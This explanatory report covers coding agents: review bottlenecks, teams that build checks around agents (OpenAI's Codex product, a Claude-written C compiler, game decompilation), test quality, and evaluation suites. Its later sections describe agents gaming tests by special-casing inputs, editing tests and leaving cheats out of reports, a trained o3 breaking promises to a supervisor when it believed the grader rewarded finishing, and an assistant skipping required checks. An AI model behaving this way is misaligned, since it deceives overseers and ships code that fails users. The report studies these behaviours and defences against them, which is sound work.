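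But volume alone doesn't explain why reviewers write more comments, since a reviewer with a long queue would be expected to write fewer. Chen and Stratton also found that a larger share of changes needed revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper, says the number of changes requested per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed flat. The August figures support the point about size, because 30% more code in 23% more pull requests means only about 6% more code in each. Pipeline Mag takes the increase in requested changes as a sign that the drafts are worse, and Chen and Stratton's model allows AI to lower the quality of what reaches the reviewer.

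In the single-company study, He and colleagues compared pull requests labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Both kinds faced the same overloaded reviewers, yet the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging and drew about 9% more human comments. So apart from the volume of code, something about AI-written code, or about the tasks people give to AI, slows reviewers down.

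AI-written changes may be harder to review because they are harder to understand, rather than because of bugs. If reviewers kept finding mistakes, one would expect more rounds of revision, but AI-written changes at that company didn't go through more. In the LeadDev survey described by Kerner, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Awan found that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer after agents arrived, which might help reviewers or might just give them more to read.

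Reviewers may also be requesting more changes because changes now take less time to make. A reviewer might accept a clumsy function if fixing it would take a colleague an afternoon, but object to it if an agent could fix it in five minutes. Requests for changes would then rise even if the drafts were as good as before.

The remaining explanation is that firms have made stricter rules for AI-written code. One of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews supports this. Woodruff reports that an engineer described outages caused by AI-generated changes, after which the company began to require senior approval for all AI-generated code. Another interviewee, a junior engineer quoted by Pipeline Mag, worked on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes and reviewed the junior's work about once a week. When only one person can approve changes, a modest increase in code can produce a very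 long wait.

It's hard to say how common such rules are. Kerner reports that only 14% of respondents to LeadDev's survey said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. This is some evidence against strict rules being the main cause, although a company can require a senior engineer's signature without any real standards for what that engineer should look for. A rule introduced after an outage, like the one in the interview, is also partly a result of bad code.

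The higher volume of pull requests probably explains much of the longer wait for a reviewer, but the extra comments and revisions suggest that the drafts are also worse or harder to follow. The evidence for stricter rules is mostly anecdotal. Hiring more reviewers would solve the problem if volume were the only cause, but if the drafts are a large part of it, the new reviewers would mainly find faults that a test could have caught before anyone opened the pull request.

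## How far do agents get when people build the checks instead of the code?

Some teams have gone well beyond adding tests, leaving all the code to agents and putting their own effort into the checks and tools around the agents. Well-documented examples include an OpenAI team that built a product for its colleagues, an Anthropic researcher who had agents write a compiler, and hobbyists who rebuilt the source code of video games. The OpenAI team had to decide what counted as correct. The Anthropic researcher could compare his agents' compiler with an established one, and the hobbyists had an original game to copy exactly.

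### A product with no hand-written code

In late August 2025, a few OpenAI engineers started a new code base with the rule that they would write none of the code themselves. Codex wrote everything, including the tests, the documentation and the release scripts. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that after five months the product had about a million lines of code, from roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used it. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. It grew from three engineers to seven and averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. The company that He and colleagues studied reached about two per working day, but it also had to maintain older code and support paying customers.

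Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on the agent's environment rather than the model. Whenever Codex failed, the engineers asked which tool or information it lacked, then had Codex add it.

Often the answer was documentation, because Codex has no access to a decision that exists only in a chat thread or in somebody's head. The engineers moved these decisions into the code base. They began with one very large instruction file, but it went out of date and left the agent less room for the task. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of designs, plans and known problems. Automated checks flag stale or badly linked pages, and an agent regularly searches for documentation that no longer matches the code and proposes corrections.

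The engineers also set strict rules for how the code fits together. Each area of the product has the same layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. A linter, a program that checks code without running it, rejects code that breaks these rules. Its error messages include instructions that agents can use to fix the problem. Lopopolo says companies usually put off this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers.

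As the amount of code grew, the bottleneck became the time people had to test the product by hand, so the engineers let Codex test it. For each change, Codex can start a separate copy of the product, click through it in a browser, take screenshots and search the logs. If an engineer asks for the product to start in under 800 milliseconds, Codex can measure the startup time, edit the code and measure again. Some tasks ran for more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

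Human review then mostly stopped. Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents to review them, and revises them until all the reviewers approve. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and agents often merge their own. Few checks can block a merge. When a test fails only some of the time, the team often runs it again later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that agents can fix mistakes with little effort, while waiting holds the team back, though he adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produced less code. The policy is also easier to defend for an internal test product, where a bad change mostly annoys colleagues, than it would be at a bank.

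The code got messier because Codex copies patterns it finds in the code base, including bad ones. For a while, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote their preferences down as rules and set agents to look for violations in the background. Most of the resulting fixes take less than a minute to review.

Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a memo on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, objects that all these measures protect the internal quality of the code, and she finds no account of how the team verifies that the product does what it should. This is a little harsh, because Codex can reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, fix it and record a second video of the product working. But somebody has to notice and report the bug first, and Codex also writes the tests that might have caught it. Lopopolo's account shows that a small team can produce and maintain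 a lot of code this way, but it gives little evidence of how well the product works, because it includes no figures for bugs or outages.

Böckeler also points out that OpenAI, which sells Codex, has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code, and that outsiders can't inspect an internal product. She doubts that the method would suit many older code bases, where a new set of strict rules might produce more warnings than anyone could deal with. Lopopolo also warns against assuming that the results will carry over to teams that haven't made a similar investment, and says his team doesn't know whether the architecture will stay coherent over several years.

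### A compiler with a rival to copy

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a February 2026 experiment in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. It was meant to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each agent worked in an isolated container without internet access, and no agent was in charge of the others. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. When it finished, a script started a new session that picked another task.

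Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment. He writes that the check has to be "nearly perfect", or Claude will solve the wrong problem. He collected existing test suites for compilers, wrote scripts to build well-known open-source programs, and designed new tests when he saw the agents make new kinds of mistakes. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks on each change.

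He also had to design the tests for agents rather than people. Long printouts use up an agent's limited working memory, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Claude keeps track of time poorly and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a quick mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent kept the same sample from run to run, so it could tell when it had broken something, and the agents' different samples together covered all the tests.

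This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix, because each agent could take a different one. But the Linux kernel was one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, a long-established C compiler, as an oracle, meaning something that decides whether an observed behaviour is right. His script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it didn't, the script moved some of those files back to GCC and tried again. If the new compiler mishandled one file out of 100, halving the list of suspects each time would find it in about seven rounds. Each agent had a different selection of files, so the agents could now work on different bugs. Some bugs appeared only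 when the new compiler handled a particular pair of files, and finding those took a further search.

After two weeks and just under $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler. It could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, as well as several widely used databases and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The agents' compiler couldn't fully replace GCC. It failed to compile some projects, and even with all optimisations on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC did with all optimisations off. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration. He tried hard to fix several of these faults, but the fixes often broke something else.

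The first stage of starting Linux on an ordinary PC needs a piece of code no larger than 32 kilobytes, but the new compiler's version was more than 60. The agents never made it small enough, and the finished compiler uses GCC for that stage. A file's size is easy to check, so the limit here was the model's ability. Carlini thought the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. Much stronger models have come out since, so a repeat of the experiment would probably get further.

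Anthropic, like OpenAI, was reporting on its own model, but Carlini listed the compiler's faults and published the code. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed it. According to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates the implementation. Carlini's disclosures and Lattner's outside review make the compiler better evidence than OpenAI's internal product. However, the task was unusually favourable, because other people had already written both the tests and a working compiler to compare against.

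### Games with an exact answer

Companies usually sell video games as machine code and keep the source code private. Decompiling a game means reconstructing source code from the machine code. The most demanding version is "matching" decompilation, in which the reconstructed code, when compiled with the original compiler and settings, must produce exactly the same bytes as the released game. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that this gives an agent a pass-or-fail check that it can run for hours without a person to grade its work.

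Volunteers used to need years to decompile a game. Ernicke reports in *Mission erfüllt* that a project to decompile the 1997 game GoldenEye 007 began in November 2016 and finished in August 2026.

At the start of 2026, agents with the same exact check could still get stuck. In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, Lewis (2026) describes using Claude to decompile the game Snowboard Kids 2. The share of matching code rose quickly from about 25% to 58%, then slowly to around 75%, where it stalled. Claude had been doing the easiest functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) first, and eventually only hard ones remained.

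Models then improved quickly. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) cites OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, which tests how well models work on programs without their source code. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most useful case is a project that began without an exact check and added one later. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a three-month project in which Heumann had agents rebuild "a popular first-person shooter". In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it, and they got through about 80% of the game. The rebuilt game launched, showed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was very readable, so Heumann and his helpers thought the project was going well.

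Much of the code was wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out parts they considered unnecessary. They had also replaced simple settings lookups with a method that was orders of magnitude slower. Heumann concluded that the reviewer couldn't do its job because nobody had properly defined correctness. The team wanted a faithful copy but also a more modern game that would run on other systems, so the reviewer could treat any deviation as an improvement. It also tended to accept the reasons the other agents gave in their comments instead of comparing their code with the original.

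Heumann then added an automatic comparison with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 and reports that the agents at first tried to pass the check without doing the work it was supposed to measure. By October, the rebuilt code contained 99% of the game's functions, 83% matched the original byte for byte, and Heumann said the game was fully playable. He put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them.

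This isn't a clean experiment, because the team also changed its mix of models and TechSpot reports that it eventually ran 17 agents. But a month of apparent progress had produced code that nobody could trust, and the team found this out by examining more than the menus and maps. The exact check also led the team to put off modernising the game and porting it to other systems, because any improvement that changes the original bytes fails the check, even a fix for a security hole.

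TechSpot adds that AI deserves only part of the credit for the recent wave of finished games. Volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of them, and the tools for taking programs apart had matured.

Some of those volunteers are unhappy with the result. On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists shared their work and tracked how much of each game they had decompiled, announced it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the site's administrator, known as Encounter, who accepts that AI can speed up the work significantly when people guide it and review the code. But Encounter says others were taking unfinished projects and rushing out versions that barely worked. The progress figures had motivated people when each fraction of a percent took real effort, but they had become "a hollow numbers game" for people who wanted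 to make the number go up. The percentage of matching code can be accurate without measuring most of what a community cares about.

### The asymmetry of verification

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and a diet invented in a minute can take years to test.

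Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because a model learns by making many attempts and getting feedback on each one. He calls this "verifier's law" and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But he also notes that a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because it leaves few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

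The law is about training, but a good check also helps a model that has already been trained, as it did for Carlini and Heumann. Wei lists five properties that matter, and the two projects with a reference program have most of them.

| Property of the check | Rebuilding a game | Writing a C compiler | Adding a feature to a commercial product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective: everyone agrees what is right | Yes, the original bytes | Mostly, through GCC and existing tests | Often not |
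| Fast: it takes seconds | Yes, for one function | Yes for most tests, no for the kernel | Yes for tests, no for customers' reactions |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, once Carlini had split up the kernel | Yes for tests, no for people trying the product |
| Low noise: the result closely tracks quality | Yes for accuracy, no for readability | Yes for correctness, less so for code quality | Only for the qualities someone thought to test |
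| Continuous: it can rank attempts | Yes, by the share that matches | Yes, by the share of tests passed | Partly, through measures such as speed |

Proof checkers, which verify each step of a mathematical proof, also do well on most of these properties.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. He adds that the environment has to be "resettable", so that each attempt can start fresh. Carlini's agents got a new container for every session, and Codex got a new copy of OpenAI's product for every change. Without a reset, one agent's mistakes could spoil the next agent's test.

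Most commercial software falls short mainly because there is no agreed answer to compare it with. Keles, who writes about software verification, asks whether two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system. They probably wouldn't, because each test reflects someone's opinion about what the system should do, such as whether the export button described earlier should handle a million rows.

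Wei is more optimistic. He says, for example, that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly verify whether it works. That is true of faults a visitor would notice, such as a photo that doesn't load, but not of hidden ones, such as private photos that strangers can open. The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that this problem is common even with household goods. Its author expects that close research into almost any object in the house would reveal flaws well worth fixing, and that companies leave them in because buyers don't know what to look for.

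Some commercial work does come with an answer key. When a bank replaces an old program, it can run both versions on the same data and compare the results. TechSpot expects agents to do well wherever this is possible. Wei points out that people can also make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance, and much of the OpenAI team's work was preparation of this kind. But someone had to decide that startup time mattered and that 800 milliseconds was good enough before Codex could work toward that target.

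ProgramBench, a benchmark that Meta released in May 2026, shows how much agents depend on having something to compare with. The agent gets a finished program that it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The documentation covers only part of the behaviour, so the agent has to run the original to find out the rest. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, four leading models spent 23% to 34% of their actions doing this. A new product has no original to run, so the team has to ask its users, who take longer to answer and may disagree.

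## How much does a passing test suite prove?

Every test needs a way to determine the right output, and researchers call the difficulty of doing this the oracle problem. A team with no existing program to copy has to decide for itself what each output should be. An agent can produce a million inputs in minutes, but determining the right output for each is hard.

A programmer writes a function to decide whether a year is a leap year. They remember that leap years come every four years, so they write one line that returns "yes" if the year divides evenly by 4. One test checks that 2023 isn't a leap year and another checks that 2024 is. Both pass. But the function is wrong about 1900, because a year that ends in 00 is a leap year only if it divides evenly by 400. Even testing every year from 1901 to 2099 wouldn't reveal the fault, because 2000 does divide evenly by 400.

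A test for 1900 would expose it, but only if the person writing the test knows the century rule. Someone who doesn't know the rule would assert that 1900 was a leap year, and that test would pass too.

### Measuring the tests

The most common measure of a test suite is coverage, the percentage of a program's lines that run during the tests. Branch coverage is stricter and also requires the tests to take both sides of every decision in the code. Coverage helps find code that no test runs, but it can't reveal code that is missing. The two leap-year tests already run the function's only line and produce both possible answers, so coverage doesn't show that the function is missing a line.

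Mutation testing is a stricter check. A tool makes many copies of the program, plants one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. The faulty copies are called mutants, and the mutation score is the share of them that make at least one test fail. If a mutant of the leap-year function divides by 5 instead of 4, the test for 2024 fails. If a mutant divides by 2, both tests still pass, because 2023 is odd and 2024 is even. The author should therefore add a test for a year like 2022, which is even but not divisible by 4. But adding more such mutants won't show that the suite needs a test for 1900, because they are all variations on a program that already lacks the century rule.

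Mutation testing works much better on a correct program. If the function contained the century rule, one mutant would leave it out and still pass the tests for 2023 and 2024, so the author would know to test 1900. A high mutation score is therefore a good sign that the tests would catch a future mistake in correct code, but a much weaker sign that the code is correct now.

AI models can also use mutants to decide which tests to write next. *RM -RF* (2026) cites a system at Meta that does this, and reports that engineers accepted more than 70% of its tests across thousands of Android classes. Models can create faults that a short test suite misses, so passing such a suite rules out little. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele and Saad (2026) gave a model a small program with its tests and asked for a faulty version that would still pass. The model succeeded 87.7% of the time on one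 set of problems and 79.1% on another, and a longer suite caught those faults.

Property-based testing replaces individual examples with a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to look for one that breaks it. The faulty function is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so a sample of 100 random years has about a 53% chance of including one of them, and a sample of 1,000 almost certainly will. The hard part is finding a rule to check. "A year and the year 400 years later should get the same answer" is true, but the faulty function satisfies it too. "Any 400 years in a row contain exactly 97 leap years" would expose the fault, but only someone who knew about the century rule would think of it.

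Fuzzing runs a program on many random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. This mostly avoids the oracle problem, because nobody needs to know the right answer to recognize a crash as a failure. But fuzzing would never catch the leap-year function's wrong answers, because the function returns them without crashing.

### An exam-grading system with 804 tests

A real project shows what a large passing test suite can miss. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading system that Weber built with Claude, without writing any code by hand. The system reads students' answers, including photographs of handwritten ones, and proposes a score with reasons for each. The teacher accepts or overrides every score. The first version took three working days. By July 2026 the system had about 9,000 lines of code and 804 tests,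 and Weber had used it to grade a real exam with 324 answers from 27 students.

She didn't review the code line by line, but she set out what each feature had to do before she prompted the assistant, which then wrote the tests before the code. One rule, that the system must never record a score until the teacher had acted, became a test almost word for word. She also tried each feature on real data before accepting it.

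Four features passed the whole suite and an automated check of the interface, then failed when she used them. One showed a security error instead of a document preview because real browsers block the technique it relied on. Another produced nothing because a length limit cut off the language model's reply. A third destroyed existing content whenever the model returned an empty reply. The fourth failed because a student's plot was too large for the model's real API to accept.

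All four faults were in places where the tests used a mock, a stand-in that returns a prepared answer. A mock behaves the way its author believes the real component behaves. If the prepared answer is always complete, tests that use the mock won't show what happens when a real answer stops halfway.

The worst fault, which did not involve mocks, made edits to one exam appear in another. The code assumed, without stating it, that question identifiers were unique across exams, but different exams reused them. Several hundred tests passed despite the fault, and a person eventually noticed it on the screen. A test that edited one exam and then opened a second with the same identifiers would have caught it, but someone would first have had to realize that two exams might share them.

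A report for students matched its specification exactly, with a checkbox for each grading criterion, but the students needed a readable explanation. This was a failure of validation, and no test based on that specification could have found it. Moving the system to a server led to more unexpected problems. For example, the export screen failed the first time anyone opened it there, because the server lacked software that Weber's machine had.

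The assistant also skipped required checks. On the fifth day, Weber introduced a rule that every change had to be submitted as a pull request, but nothing enforced it. That day she also proposed moving the scoring rules, which were repeated in every screen, into one place. The assistant called this over-engineering, and she took its advice not to do it. When the system gained a second way of grading that afternoon, about fifteen screens began to show wrong or empty results. While repairing them, the assistant made many changes in a row without stopping. Only 5 of that day's 39 code commits came with a written specification, and eight versions of the interface went out without a test. The lapse was obvious in the records afterwards, but nobody noticed it at the time.

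On the sixth day, a guard blocked the assistant from writing to the main version of the code. After that, 26 of 27 code changes came with a test and 22 with a specification.

Weber and colleagues argue that this was a hard test of the claim that evaluation is now the bottleneck, because Weber was the developer, the user and the expert on grading, and so could easily provide a trustworthy opinion. Evaluation still limited progress, because the tests exercised the wrong things or the assistant didn't stop for the check. The argument is fair, but the evidence has a large gap because the paper selects incidents that changed the process or escaped the tests and doesn't count the faults that the tests caught. It therefore doesn't show how good the 804 tests were overall. The improvement after the guard also comes from one developer's before-and-after comparison. A second project with enforced checks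 from the start didn't repeat the failures, but it had the same developer and assistant.

### How good are the tests that agents write?

Meiklejohn, a developer who builds an app for concert-goers mostly with agents, had similar trouble with more than 150 tests that Claude had written to operate the whole app through a browser, as a user would. In *The Structural Engineer's Other Job*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a button that people tap to say they are going to a show, which should also create a post in their friends' feeds. The app saved the attendance but didn't create the post, and it took him days to notice how quiet the feed was. The test checked that the button was on the page but never opened the feed. He thinks this happens because the agent writes the test straight after the feature, so the test is based on the code rather than on what the user is trying to do.

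By the usual measures, though, AI-written tests are good. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared tests from ten model configurations with tests written by human programmers. The models' tests caught 90.2% to 96.2% of mutants, while the human tests caught 88.3% on the classes where they ran. Coverage was close to its maximum throughout, so it didn't help distinguish good suites from bad ones.

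Those scores are for tests of code that already worked. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write 101,123 tests for 318 pieces of real Java code, each with a buggy version and a fixed version. When the models worked from the fixed code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also caught more of the real bugs, with a strong correlation of 0.86. When they worked from the buggy code, coverage had almost no relationship to whether the tests would catch the bug.

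In one of their examples, a function compares two pieces of text, and the buggy version wrongly treats two copies of "abc" as different when the program stores them in different ways. A model wrote a test requiring the two to be equal when it was given the fixed code, but it wrote one requiring them to be different when it was given the buggy code. The second test passes on the buggy code and will fail once somebody fixes the bug.

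The models in this study date from 2025 and were given only the code, with no description of what it should do. An agent that has a specification can do better. But an agent testing a feature it has just written is in a similar position if it bases the tests on its own code.

The danger is greater when the agent has misread the specification. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, point out that the agent then writes both the program and the tests from the same wrong reading, so the tests pass even though both are wrong. An agent that treats every fourth year as a leap year will write a faulty function and a test that expects 1900 to be a leap year. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misreading from the code or the first agent's notes. Even then, two copies of one model were trained on the same data and may make the same mistake.

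Sion and April tested this on three small services, including one for booking rooms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. The researchers then measured how many of 46 planted faults different sets of tests would catch.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The agent that built the program | 85.1% |
| The same model, starting afresh from the specification | 95.4% |
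| A model from another company (GPT-5.5), starting afresh | 85.1% |

A fresh start helped because the builder hadn't tested some of what it had got right. For instance, its code correctly avoided charging a user twice if they retried a payment after logging in again, but none of its tests checked this, so a later change could have broken it unnoticed. The theory suggests that a fresh start helps because the builder's tests repeat its misreadings, but every program that the agents built was correct, so there were no misreadings to repeat. They were probably rare because the specifications were precise and the services small. The shared misunderstanding is still a good argument, and the text-comparison example shows something similar, but this experiment doesn't demonstrate it. It also doesn't show that a second company's model is useless, because GPT-5.5 may just have written weaker tests.

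Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the independent tests were wrong, usually because they demanded something that the specification had left open. Even this small share matters, because a single wrong test is enough to block a change. If the researchers had required every program to pass all the fresh Claude tests, they would have rejected 8 of 15 correct programs, even after they fixed a fault in their test runner that had made the results look worse. However, when the fresh verifier worked from the specification alone, it flagged at least one unclear point in 91% of runs, and it is useful to find such points before anyone writes the code.

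### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent that keeps running the tests until they pass may find a way to pass them without doing the task. Some agents edit or delete the failing test. Others write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. A few interfere with how the test compares results. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also found agents reasoning about how a hidden grader worked before settling on a change.

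It's usually hard to tell whether an agent passed a test suite honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made cheating detectable by altering tests to contradict the written task and telling agents that the written task took priority. In the leap-year example, the description would give the correct rule while a test required 2023 to be a leap year. No honest solution can pass, so every pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on tasks from real software projects with one altered test, and 2.9% of the time on small, self-contained problems.

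*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) repeated the experiment on small problems with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Every pass came from a special case. Repeated failure doesn't seem to have led the agents to cheat. In 16 of 55 cases the agent wrote the special case in its first draft, before running any tests, and the agents that cheated hadn't failed more often beforehand than those that didn't.

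When Ghosh asked the agents for a final report, all 55 plainly named the special case. When nobody asked, Sonnet and Opus didn't mention it in any of their 52 cases. A team could learn about many of these special cases just by asking for a report.

These percentages come from tasks that agents can't complete honestly, unlike most real tasks. The two studies also used different models and set-ups, so they don't show whether cheating is becoming rarer. But real projects do contain tests that contradict their documentation, and a developer would want to be told about the contradiction, not given code that hides it.

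On ordinary tasks, gaming is harder to separate from unfinished work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large tasks, up to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that used the features together. They passed nearly all the visible tests and often far fewer of the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates grew with program size, and at the 90th percentile it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. One agent's "compiler" was 2,900 lines of memorised test inputs, which is clearly cheating. But SpecBench counts the whole gap as gaming, including programs whose features worked alone but failed in combination, and many of the agents that wrote those programs may have done their best.

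Cheating can also make an agent's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR was estimating the length of task the model could complete half the time, based on how long a person would need. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

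### Learning to please the grader

Part of the explanation may be how companies train these models. Wei argues that easily checked tasks are the easiest to train on. But reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts, rewards whatever the grader accepts.

Training could produce a model that wants to do what its users intend, or one that tries to work out what the grader rewards. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told them apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's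 leadership wanted honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse.

Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but found they could finish a coding task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
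| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports, gave a similar result. Later versions also sided with the grader more on harmless questions of coding style, though on two of the four main coding evaluations the increase was small and the evidence was mixed. These were unfinished versions of a model that is now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The trend during training matters more, because companies are using more of this kind of training.

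Developers usually correct a model's bad habit by adding training tasks on which the habit fails. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since a model good at guessing what each grader rewards will score well on the new tasks too.

### What stops agents from gaming the tests?

Hiding the tests works best against cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, it cut successful cheating to almost zero, since an agent can't write a special case for an input it has never seen. It also made agents worse at ordinary tasks, presumably because they could no longer learn from their failures. Sion and April suggest a compromise: keep the tests hidden, but give the agent an example of each failure, with the input, the result and the violated requirement. Hiding the tests is also less effective if the agent can find out what they contain. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's finding that GPT-5.6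 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

If tests are read-only, agents can learn from failures but can't edit the tests. This helped with Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, because it cheated mainly by editing tests. It would not have prevented the 55 cases that Ghosh found, since none of those agents left an edited test behind.

Clear instructions take little effort to write, and both they and a way for the agent to stop and report a problem with the task can be surprisingly effective.

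| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions about faulty tests | GPT-5, small problems | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions about faulty tests | GPT-5, real software projects | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5, real software projects | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | o3, real software projects | 49% | 12% |
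| Notice that an AI reviewer will read the session | Sonnet 5.5, small problems | 37% | 13% |
| Instruction not to write special cases for tests | Sonnet 5.5, small problems | 37% | 2% |

The strict instructions did far less on real software projects, which are closer to most developers' work. The option to stop also had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on OpenAI's models.

A model that behaves well when a notice tells it to expect a reviewer may behave differently when it doesn't expect one. Ghosh tested this by falsely telling Sonnet that one of its tools was unrecorded. None of the remaining cheats used that tool, but there were only four, so this is weak reassurance. A plain instruction worked at least as well as a warning about being watched, which is more encouraging.

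Teams can also combine different kinds of grader, so that an agent would have to fool several at once. Ghosh's fixed rules for detecting things like edited tests and test values copied into the code caught 27 of the 55 cheats, while an AI judge that read the full record caught all 55. AI judges do worse on complicated work. In ImpossibleBench, they caught 86% to 89% of cheating on small problems but only 42% to 65% on real software projects.

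Højmark and colleagues argue that a model can learn to guess what each grader rewards, so there is less reason to expect that varying the graders during training would solve the problem. Keeping some graders out of training altogether might help, because the model would get no practice at scoring well with them, though it could still guess what they reward.

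## What does it take to build a good evaluation suite for coding agents?

Hidden tests make an agent's score harder to fake, but whether the score measures something useful depends on the rest of the evaluation suite. Researchers use public suites, called benchmarks, to compare models from different companies. A company uses its private suite for narrower purposes, such as checking whether last week's change made its own agent worse.

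Anthropic started Claude Code without an evaluation suite, relying on feedback from staff and outside users. It then added evaluations for narrow behaviors such as concision and file editing, and later for vaguer ones such as over-engineering. Anthropic says that teams without evaluations often learn of a problem when users complain that the agent feels worse. They then must guess the cause and hope that the fix breaks nothing else.

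### Building a suite step by step

For a suite of faults like the broken export button, a team should use real bug reports, since invented bugs may not resemble real ones. It should also check which projects the reports come from. The original SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, had 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects, but 850 of them came from the web framework Django (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). More than a third of the score therefore depended on how well a model handled Django.

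Old bug reports were written for colleagues who already knew the background, so the team has to add whatever a newcomer couldn't work out from the code. Adding too much is also a mistake, because working out what a vague request means is part of the job. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gives an example of too much detail from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench. The task description specifies the functions to copy, the exact version to match and the speed to reach. An agent could do well on that task and still mishandle a one-line request from a colleague.

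Next, the team freezes the environment by saving the code as it stood just before the fix, with the same version of every library. Each attempt gets a fresh copy. This can be difficult. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI explains that it leaves out 16 of the 500 problems in a later version of SWE-bench because they don't run reliably on its machines. Some tests for these problems need network access, and some need library versions that clash.

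A basic grader for a bug fix runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the agent fixes the bug. The other already passes and should still pass afterward, so a failure there means the agent has broken something else. Tests don't measure readability, so the team may add a human or AI reviewer for that.

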